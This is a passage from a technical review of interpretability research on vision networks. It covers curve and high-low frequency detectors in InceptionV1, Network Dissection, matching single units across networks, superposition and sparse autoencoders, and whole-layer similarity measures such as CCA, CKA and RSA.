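Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing more than 45 degrees away. When 3b:379 responded strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the weak cases.

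The weak cases matter less if each image is weighted by how strongly the unit responds to it. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on ninety images and 100 on ten. The weak responses are nine times as common, but they contribute only 90 of a total output of 1,090, or 8%. Weighted this way, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and when they visualised which lower units had caused the response, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. Still, 45% is a lot to explain this way, and the hand-labelled images alone would not rule out a weak second function.

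The artificial images are stronger evidence. Simple drawings of curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. As an image rotates, each unit's activation peaks at its preferred orientation and falls off on both sides, while the next unit in the family becomes more active. Colour and brightness make little difference. Sharp corners activate the units less than curves do, and rounding the corners increases the response. But barely visible changes to a drawing can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

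The weights show how the network builds this detector from edges. First-layer Gabor kernels usually come in pairs with opposite signs, such as $V$ from the first section and its negative $-V$. After ReLU, $V$ outputs 240 for the dark-to-bright edge and 0 for the mirror image, and $-V$ does the reverse. A second-layer unit that sums these outputs gives 240 in both cases, so it detects a vertical edge whichever side is bright. InceptionV1's second layer contains many such units, known as complex Gabors. The third layer combines edge detectors into detectors for short lines and tiny curves, and the fourth, mixed3a, combines those into early curve detectors.

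In mixed3b, early curve detectors of similar orientation supply the arc of positive weights described earlier. Early curve detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, and the whole pattern rotates with each family member's preferred orientation. The weights in these diagrams are approximate because Olah and colleagues multiplied two successive convolutions together and ignored the ReLU between them.

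In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation by building a small network and setting its weights by hand according to this scheme. Its artificial curve units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The scheme is therefore enough to produce curve detection, although the real units also have many small weights that nobody has explained.

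### A catalogue of early vision

In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used feature visualisations, training images and weights to sort all 1,056 units of the first five layers into families.

| Layer | Units | Typical families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast less tied to position, low-frequency patterns |
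| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, high-low frequency detectors, small circles and eyes, triangles, black-and-white detectors |
| mixed3b | 480 | Curves, circles, spirals, object boundaries, fur, small heads |

High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often occurs where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. They are a more interesting test than curve detectors because nobody had expected them. A researcher who looks for curve detectors may be inclined to see them, but expectation can hardly explain the discovery of high-low frequency detectors.

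The *Overview* acknowledges that its families of units are ad hoc. Some probably reflect real groupings, while others are "categories of convenience". Some units got months of attention and others a few minutes. Many units in mixed3b have no simple description. Some, for example, seem to be an intermediate step toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

### The same families in other networks

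In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues based their universality claim on curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. They reported finding both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, in networks trained on Places365 (photographs of scenes) instead of ImageNet, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. Their printed examples come from AlexNet, InceptionV1, the 19-layer VGG and a 50-layer ResNet. They thought universality was probably true, but did not settle whether these low-level features are typical or exceptional.

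They also said that better evidence would come from characterising several features thoroughly, showing that these features and not merely correlated ones form in many models, and then showing that the same weights connect them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) partly does this for one family. It matches individual units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet with counterparts among the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. All of them lie between 29% and 33% of the way through their network, and in each network the family covers all orientations, although the exact orientations differ somewhat.

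The article then compares how the networks build these units, by factorising the weights. If $W^d_{c,p}$ is the weight from lower unit $c$ at position $p$ to detector $d$, the method looks for an approximation

$$W^d_{c,p}\approx h_c\,s^d_p+l_c\,t^d_p,\qquad h_c,l_c\ge 0$$

The lists $h$ and $l$ give the degree to which each lower unit belongs to each of two groups, and the maps $s^d$ and $t^d$ show where activity in each group excites or inhibits detector $d$. In InceptionV1, one group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, in any orientation. The two maps are nearly opposite in sign, so one group excites the detector where the other inhibits it. The same two groups appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet. The factorisation always returns two groups, so their number is not evidence of similarity, but it did not have to separate high frequencies cleanly from low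 ones in every network.

Entezari and Bair (2019) provide independent evidence. They showed AlexNet simple shapes to look for the sensitivity to blur that neuroscientists had found in macaque cortex. Some early and middle units responded to boundaries between blurred and sharp regions, which sounds very much like a high-low frequency detector. Because they were not trying to match units between networks, they were less likely to find a match by looking selectively.

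The main weakness of the other comparisons is that they search selectively. They start with a known family and look through hundreds of units in another network for something similar, so they can show that the family recurs but not how many of the other network's units have no counterpart. Both families also come from roughly the first third of the network. The comparisons therefore support the claim that a few detectors just beyond the first layer recur, but they provide very little evidence about the deeper half.

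### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, covered the deeper layers by automating the judgement. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for colours, textures, materials, scenes, object parts and objects, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. The positions above the threshold, enlarged to the size of the image, form a mask $M_k$, which they compare with the labelled region $L_c$ of each concept $c$:

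$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}$$

The sums run over the images, and IoU stands for intersection over union. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If it exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, it is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

That threshold can be lenient. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 100 pixels are in both. The score is 100/2,400 = 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 90% of the pixels it picks out aren't part of a lamp. But for common concepts the threshold is strict. A mask covers about 0.5% of the image area, so a colour that fills 12.5% of it can score at most 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, and no unit can count as a detector for it, however well it responds.

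In AlexNet, whether trained on ImageNet or on scenes, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where they accepted 82% of descriptions written by people. The broad trend from simple to complex is credible and agrees with the InceptionV1 catalogue, but the individual labels in early layers are poor.

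Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units detect concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which mixes the units but preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the mixtures had done as well as the original units, there would be little reason to look for the same unit in another network.

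Three AlexNets retrained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Similar counts are limited evidence of universality, because two networks can each have forty object detectors for different objects. The number of detectors clearly depended on the training data and task. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet, networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and a network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors.

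Even units with the same label may be different detectors. In one set of results from MIT CSAIL, which developed the method, 13 of 96 first-layer units pass the threshold, and five of them are labelled "veined" and three "red". If a second network has one "veined" unit, the label doesn't show which of the five is its counterpart, or whether any is. The *Overview* also criticises such labels. Unit 3b:372 correlates best with cats but seems to detect whiskers pointing left. Another network's "cat" unit might detect ears, and the two would share a label, and often be active on the same photographs, without being the same detector.

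### Units with several jobs and families with gaps

Many units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated features. InceptionV1's unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation confirms that it detects each of these separately, not something they have in common.

Olah and colleagues traced one way they arise. Layer mixed4c contains a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, and no unit detects only cars. They call this superposition and think it saves space, because a layer with $n$ units has only $n$ perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. This is a serious problem for comparing networks,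 because a second network could represent cars just as well but spread them over its bird units, and then no unit of one network would match a unit of the other.

The curve family has a related problem. Its tuning curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. "Double curve" units, which respond to two quite different orientations, help fill them. Anyone comparing two networks by their curve units could mistake such gaps for a real difference.

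Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors in combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a sum over a large set of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training penalises the strengths $f_i$, so only a few are above zero for any image. Each direction is a candidate feature, whether or not it coincides with a unit. In mixed3b, some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves in the gaps between those units. The double curve unit 3b:359 split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank as the penalty increased.

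Gorton calls this a very early report and relies on chosen examples. Still, the report answers the objection for this family, because the network represents the missing orientations and only the list of units was incomplete.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that even Gorton's features divide up something continuous. They used an autoencoder built from groups of directions, and a single group captured InceptionV1's curves at every orientation. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, its representation traces a closed loop. They split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn, and the first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second wave is the same for a curve and its upside-down version, which would explain why some units respond to both.

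Fel and colleagues consider the large number of separate curve features an artefact of ordinary autoencoders. They may well be right about the features, but the ten units are physically part of the network, and the next layer gets its input from them. The loop suggests that two networks could represent the same range of curves with units at different orientations, as the high-low frequency families do. The families would then recur even though many individual units had no exact match. Fel and colleagues analysed curves only in InceptionV1, so it is an open question whether other networks contain the same loop.

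Recent checks across architectures look more at autoencoder features than at raw units. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers labelled about 6,600 of these features by hand, 200 from each layer of three vision transformers. They found the familiar progression from colours and lines to objects. When they repeated the tuning-curve experiment, features in the second layer of one transformer each responded most strongly to a particular curve orientation, and together they covered the full circle. This is the best evidence that curve detection isn't peculiar to convolutional networks, though it concerns features and not the transformers' raw units, which raters found harder to interpret at every depth.

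*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits one shared set of features to several models at once. One of these features, "curves", responds more strongly to large curves in DINOv2 than in the other models. Joint training favours features the models have in common, so the method is good at finding shared features but can't estimate how much is shared.

Looking at units one by one doesn't scale to whole networks, and automatic matching has largely replaced it. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched units between transformers and found that larger models share more units, but a smaller fraction of the total. The shared units are also more selective than the rest. Dravid and colleagues' explanation is that a unit dominated by one feature can recur in another network, while a unit that responds to many features mixes them in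 a way specific to its own network.

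## Matching single units between networks by their responses

Counting the units that have no counterpart requires comparing every unit in a layer with every unit in the same layer of another network. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this for AlexNet in *Convergent Learning*.

### Four networks and a table of correlations

Four networks were trained on ImageNet, differing only in their random starting weights. They used AlexNet's architecture without its split into two halves, so any grouping among the units had to come from training. Each network classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly.

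They then ran the validation images through all four networks and recorded the output of every unit. In a convolutional layer, a unit has one output for each position, 55×55 of them in conv1 (the first convolutional layer) and 13×13 in conv5 (the last), and each position counts as a separate sample. If unit $i$ of one network has output $x_i$ and unit $j$ of the other has output $y_j$, their correlation is

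$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(x_i-\mu_i)(y_j-\nu_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and positions, $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$ are the mean outputs, and $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$ are the standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the two outputs always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Two conv1 layers with 96 units each give a 96×96 table of these values.

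Correlation ignores how strongly a unit responds overall, which is useful because similar units can differ a lot in strength. In conv2, one network's unit for horizontal lines had an average output of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other networks averaged about 27. But correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one output narrows down the other, whatever the form of the relationship. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same.

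### Best partners and unique partners

There are two natural ways to pair up units from such a table. Take two layers with three units each, numbered in the first network and lettered in the second:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **3** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Best-match pairing, which Li and colleagues call semi-matching, takes the highest correlation in each row. It pairs units 1 and 2 with a and unit 3 with b, leaving c unmatched. The average correlation of these pairs is 0.8.

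One-to-one matching uses every unit exactly once and maximises the total correlation. Of the six possible assignments, the best is 1–a, 2–c and 3–b, with a total of 2.0 and an average of 0.67. Unit 2 correlates well with a, but a is matched with unit 1, so unit 2 is matched with c at a correlation of 0.4. Unlike one-to-one matching, best-match pairing depends on which network it starts from. Starting from the lettered units instead of the numbered ones pairs a with 1, b with 3 and c with 2, and the average falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

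For most conv1 units, the two methods gave the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six units and another with five, one-to-one matching has to pair one of the six with an almost unrelated unit. When they clustered units by correlation, they found such groups, including four units in one network and three in another that all responded to green objects.

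### Agreement from conv1 to conv5

The table below gives the share of units in the first network that had no partner above 0.5 in the second. The last two columns come from a prediction test described further down.

| Layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Lowest error at any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 |
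| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

About 80 of the 96 units in conv1 have a match in another network, compared with only about 31 of 384 in conv4. Agreement falls steadily over the first four layers and then partly recovers.

Li and colleagues rank conv5 inconsistently. In their main text they list conv1 and conv5 as the layers with the highest average correlations, but in the next sentence they group conv5 with the less convergent layers. In a figure caption they call conv1 the most convergent layer and conv4 the least. The caption fits the percentages, which put conv5 fourth out of five. An average can rank layers differently from a share above a threshold, but it is safest to conclude only that conv4 matches worst and conv5 somewhat better. Li and colleagues suspect that the weaker matching is linked to co-adaptation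 in the middle layers, which Yosinski and colleagues had found a year earlier.

The percentages come from a single pair of networks, and the threshold is arbitrary. At a correlation of 0.5, one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance, so two units can pass the threshold without detecting the same thing. Two curve detectors at neighbouring orientations could fall below it even though they belong to the same family. Li and colleagues also present the percentages as showing a lack of one-to-one matches, so the unmatched units may include some, like unit 2 in the example, whose good partner was already matched to another unit.

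*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) provides indirect evidence that units in early layers match better between networks. At successive points in training, the study computed the reordering of units that best aligned two networks and compared it with the one found at the end. In the lower layers, more units already had their final partner early in training, though a unit can keep the same partner without matching it closely.

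### Predicting one unit from several

A unit without a good partner might still be a simple combination of a few units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted the outputs $y$ of one network's layer from the outputs $x$ of the other's, using a matrix of weights $W$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-Wx\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units in each prediction. Predicting a unit would take only one weight if the units of the two layers corresponded one to one, but might take dozens if the layers only spanned the same space.

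Without a penalty, the error was 0.170 in conv1 and rose to 0.478 in conv4. The heaviest penalty, which should force nearly all the weights to zero, gave errors between 0.48 and 0.52 in every layer, so about 0.5 is presumably the error with no information from the other network. Compared with this baseline, the best conv1 model reduces the error by about two thirds, the best conv2 model by a third, and the best conv4 and conv5 models by only about 15% and 13%. This test does not show the recovery in conv5.

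In the first two layers, predictions stayed nearly as good when most of the weights were zero. Li and colleagues chose sparse models that used an average of 4.7 units to predict each conv1 unit, with an error of 0.235, and 2.5 units to predict each conv2 unit, with an error of 0.392. Because the conv2 predictions were much worse, the lower number of units doesn't mean that conv2 units correspond more closely. Li and colleagues conclude that some features in these layers belong to a single unit that every network learns, while others are spread over a handful of units.

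They drew no firm conclusion for conv3 to conv5, where predictions were poor even without a penalty, because either the networks had learned different things or the fitting procedure had failed to find good weights. Their results suggest that the fitting was at least part of the problem. In conv4, a small penalty reduced the error from 0.478 to 0.423. A penalty can't lower the best achievable error on the training data, so unless the model without a penalty had overfitted, it can't have been close to its optimum when training stopped after 4,500 steps. The deep layers may therefore be more predictable than the table suggests.

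### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a more systematic way to compare groups. They start from the fact that the next layer receives only weighted sums of a layer's outputs. Two groups of units are therefore equivalent if every weighted sum that one can produce is also available from the other. Write unit $v$'s outputs on all test images as one long vector $z_v$. A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other match, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if

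$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x,\mathrm{span}(z_Y))\le\epsilon\,|z_x|\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{dist}(z_y,\mathrm{span}(z_X))\le\epsilon\,|z_y|$$

for every $x$ in $X$ and every $y$ in $Y$, where the span of a group is the set of all its weighted sums.

The algorithm for finding the largest match starts with all the units in both layers and deletes any unit that the remaining units in the other layer can't reproduce within the tolerance. Each deletion can make further units impossible to reproduce, so the algorithm repeats the check until it finds no more units to delete. The similarity of the two layers is the share of units that remain.

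Networks A ($V$ and $H$) and C ($V+H$ and $V-H$) from the first section span the same subspace before ReLU, so all four units remain and the similarity is 1. No smaller group matches, because neither $V+H$ nor $V-H$ by itself can reproduce $V$. Wang and colleagues call a match that can't be split into smaller ones a simple match. Large simple matches would mean only that the networks share subspaces, but many simple matches between single units would mean that they share detectors too.

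The experiments used VGGs and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five sets of starting weights in each experiment. The similarity was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in the deeper networks. It was higher near the input and usually also near the output. Even those layers had few small simple matches, so almost no single unit had its own counterpart.

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher similarity at the two ends to causes other than shared detectors. Accurate networks must produce similar outputs, which forces the layers just before the output to be similar too. A 16-layer VGG trained on ImageNet showed no such rise, which they attribute to its lower accuracy. Near the input, kernels have few weights, so they have little room to differ. Even random kernels in VGG's first layer preserve the whole patch before ReLU, as noted earlier, so two sets of them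 would span the same space. Two untrained networks also showed some similarity.

The near-zero values in the middle layers look more dramatic than the results of Li and colleagues, but the criterion is much stricter. With a tolerance of 0.5, a group has to account for 75% of a unit's squared length, whereas a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of its variance. Partial agreement that falls short of the threshold adds nothing to the similarity. Suppose every unit is the sum of one feature that both networks share and one private feature of equal strength. Each unit then correlates at 0.5 with its counterpart, but the similarity is zero at any tolerance below 0.87.

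Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks differ or the measure is poor. In *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, Johnson (2019) argued for the second explanation, giving an example in which the match is zero although the two representations are isomorphic as vector spaces. But any two vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic, so this doesn't show that the two networks have learned anything related. The all-or-nothing rule is a more serious problem with the measure.

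### Matches across architectures

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for units that recur in very different models. They compared eight models, including ResNets trained with and without labels, vision transformers and three image generators. They produced 1,600 images with a generator and fed them to the other models. They then scaled the units' response maps to the same size and correlated them over all images and positions. They compared units from all layers, not just corresponding ones.

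They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. If each unit had to be the other's single best match, the 3×3 example would have two pairs, 1–a and 3–b. Unit 2 would have no partner because its best match is a, whose own best match is 1. To extend a match to several models, they required the same generator unit to have a partner in each model.

*Rosetta Neurons* typically found about 50 shared concepts, from contours and colours to noses and hands. That is few compared with the more than 20,000 channels of a 50-layer ResNet, but the test is demanding, since a concept has to appear in every model compared. The paper gives no count by layer, so it offers little evidence about depth, although the concepts clearly go well beyond edges and colours.

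Some of the matches are also doubtful. In one image of a dog with its mouth closed, the units for a dog's tongue in two models still responded where the tongue would normally be. The models may therefore share a response to the surroundings rather than to the tongue itself.

### Chance matches and wide layers

When each unit is paired with its most correlated unit in another network, the best correlation tends to rise with the number of candidates, even if the units are unrelated. Suppose the correlations between unrelated units follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 96 is then about 0.25 on average, and the best of 384 about 0.30. Best-match pairing is therefore biased in favour of wide layers. This bias strengthens the AlexNet result, because conv4 has four times as many candidates as conv1 and still matches far worse.

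Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an extreme example. Networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit of one correlates with any unit of the other. If a third network, Z, contains copies of all six, best-match pairing scores X and Y at 0 but finds both perfectly similar to Z. Their remedy is to give each layer a total weight of 1, divided equally among its units. Every unit passes all its weight on to units in the other layer and may split it:

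$$s=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c_{ij},\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_x},\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_y}$$

where $P_{ij}\ge 0$ is the weight that passes from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the widths. Each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can accept only 1/6, so the score of X and Z falls to 0.5. For layers of equal width, the score is simply the average correlation under one-to-one matching. With this measure, Khosla and Williams found that the responses of individual units agree more than chance would predict even in deep layers. The low figures for AlexNet's conv4 therefore shouldn't be read as no agreement at all.

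Keeping only mutual best matches, as *Rosetta Neurons* does in a looser form, removes many poor pairs but sets no minimum correlation. If the correlations between two layers of $N$ units were independent random numbers, each entry of the correlation matrix would have probability $1/(2N-1)$ of being the largest in both its row and its column, so about $N/2$ pairs would pass by chance. Real correlations are far from independent, so one has to measure the chance level.

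In their 2026 study of transformers, Dravid and colleagues matched two units only if each was the other's best match. When they shuffled one model's outputs, so that the correlations compared responses to different inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks also produced few matches. Among pairs of language models that differed only in their seed, the smallest pair shared 517 of 3,072 units after training, up from 51 before, and the largest shared 5,178 of 98,304, up from 106. Most of these matches therefore can't be accidents of the procedure. However, shuffling also destroys incidental correlations, such as those between two different detectors that are both more active on cluttered images, so it doesn't show that every matched pair detects the same thing.

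In the same counts, the shared fraction depends heavily on model size, falling from 17% in the smallest model to 5% in the largest. Across model families, the number of matches grew roughly as $N^{0.5}$ to $N^{0.7}$, where $N$ is the total number of units. At an exponent of 0.6, doubling the units gives about 1.5 times as many matches and reduces the shared fraction by about a quarter. Allowing more than one best match raised the counts but hardly changed the exponents.

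Dravid and colleagues also looked at how matches varied with depth, and found no pattern that held across sizes and kinds of model. Some models had more matches in early layers, but others didn't. The decline in AlexNet may therefore not carry over to transformers, although the comparison isn't exact because Dravid and colleagues could match units from different layers.

### The same features, divided up differently

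Superposition can also lower the correlations, since two networks may spread the same features over their units differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how large the effect is. Suppose each unit in one network responds to a single feature, while each unit in the other responds to $n$ features equally, and the features are uncorrelated. The best possible correlation between a unit of one and a unit of the other is then

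$$c=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

which is 0.58 for three features and exactly 0.5 for four. A unit that mixes five features equally would therefore have no partner above the threshold of Li and colleagues, even though the other network has a dedicated unit for each of them. Two networks that both mix features can also miss each other. If one pairs features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best correlation is again 0.5.

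To see whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of tiny networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units and reconstruct them. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random seed. The researchers then compared how each unit combined the features that both networks had learned. Almost every unit's best match in the other network scored below 0.5.

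They then used sparse autoencoders, as Gorton did for curves, to rewrite each network's activations as separate features, and compared those features instead of the units. The soft matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units. It fell with 8 units, probably because the two networks had kept different features, so there was less agreement to uncover.

The same procedure also raised the scores of ImageNet networks in their deep layers. The procedure doesn't make the units more alike, but the higher scores suggest that a lack of matching units in those layers makes the networks look more different than they are. This also fits the prediction results for AlexNet, where even the first two layers spread some features over several units.

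## Comparing whole layers when the units differ

As with networks A and C, two layers can carry the same information even if none of their units match. Suppose a layer in network D has two units. With each unit's average subtracted, their outputs on four images are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Each image can be plotted as a point, with one axis per unit. In network E, the same points are rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 1.41), (−1.41, 1.41), (−1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, −1.41). Every unit of D correlates at 0.71, in absolute value, with every unit of E. But the distances between the points are unchanged. In both networks, the first and second are 2.83 apart, and the first and third are 4 apart.

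The effect is stronger in larger layers. Under the $1/\sqrt n$ rule for units that mix features, a rotation that mixes 64 uncorrelated units of equal variance in equal parts lowers every correlation between old and new units to 0.125 in magnitude, although the next layer could still recover the old units exactly.

Network F has the opposite problem. It keeps D's units but triples the output of the second one. Each unit still correlates perfectly with its counterpart in D, and the next layer can compute what it did before by dividing its weights on the second unit by three, but the distances between the images change.

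### Scores for a pair of layers

To compare two whole layers, we record their outputs on the same $n$ images in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. We then subtract the mean from each column.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first layer's units and a weighted sum of the second layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible:

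$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

It then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as units in the smaller layer. The score is the average of the correlations $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$. An invertible linear map of either layer leaves this score unchanged, because the weights $a$ and $b$ can undo the map.

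The average gives a direction that is mostly noise the same weight as one that carries most of the signal. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), introduced by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), therefore ranks each layer's directions by variance, keeps enough of the top ones to account for 99% of the variance, and applies CCA only to those.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the images instead of the units. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains one number for each pair of images, which is large if the layer responds to both in the same way. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, with each matrix read as one long list of numbers. In its linear form it equals

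$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and also compares images. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, it computes the distance $d_{ij}$ between the layer's two response patterns, and then correlates the list of distances from one network with the list from the other. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, square this correlation and call the result representational consistency:

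$$\mathrm{consistency}=\mathrm{corr}\bigl(d^X_{ij},\,d^Y_{ij}\bigr)^2,\qquad i<j$$

The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection $Q$ of one layer onto the other:

$$d^2=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|Y-XQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If one first scales both layers to length 1, $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ is a similarity between 0 and 1.

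| Score | Changes it ignores | D and E (rotated) | D and F (one unit tripled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of matched units | Order and scale of units | 0.71 | 1 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.89 |
| RSA correlation, squared Euclidean distances | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.45 |

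A linear map leaves the SVCCA result unchanged only if it doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps. The RSA result depends on the choice of distance. Neuroscience usually uses correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two response patterns. With this distance, rotating the units can change the result somewhat.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that no score can ignore both rotations and the scales of single units while still registering other linear changes. Every invertible linear map consists of a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and another rotation, so a score that ignores both kinds of change ignores all such maps. They made their score, CKA, sensitive to the scales of single units because networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions and gradient descent learns along those directions first. As a result, CKA treats D and F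 as different even though the next layer can compute exactly the same things from both.

### First results by depth

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare a plain convolutional network with a ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. The lower layers were noticeably similar, and the similarity fell steadily towards the top. Two copies of the plain network with different starting weights instead agreed more in the first and last layers than in the middle. Li and colleagues had found roughly the same pattern for single units in AlexNet.

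They also tested how much the network relies on the directions two copies share. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, they kept only the 25 directions that matched best between the copies, and accuracy hardly fell. Keeping 100 single units in such a layer, chosen for their closeness to the top 20 directions, gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions themselves. So the shared directions in such a layer are useful for the task but spread over many units, which is why matching single units can miss them.

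Kornblith and colleagues questioned whether SVCCA was good enough for such profiles. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer in 99.3% of cases and linear regression in 45.4%. SVCCA did so in 9.9% or 15.1%, depending on how one averages the correlations, which is close to random guessing. CCA passed the test easily in transformers, where all layers have the same width, so the failure is not general, but it does make the SVCCA profiles for convolutional networks less trustworthy.

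Passing this test shows that CKA can rank layers, but not that a CKA of 0.9 means the same thing at every depth. The CKA results still suggest that similarity also declines with depth by this measure, since networks trained on CIFAR-10 resembled those trained on CIFAR-100 more in their early layers than in their later ones.

### Ten networks that differ only in their starting weights

Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a network with nine convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. They varied only the starting weights, keeping even the order of the training images the same. They then ran 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, through each copy, which gave 499,500 pairwise distances per layer. They computed the consistency for all 45 pairs of copies.

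In the first layer, the copies were nearly identical. Consistency then fell gradually to 44% in the ninth layer, although all the copies were about equally accurate. In a second design with seven layers, it fell to 71%. Consistency fell about as much between networks trained on two separate halves of the CIFAR-10 images as it did between copies with different starting weights.

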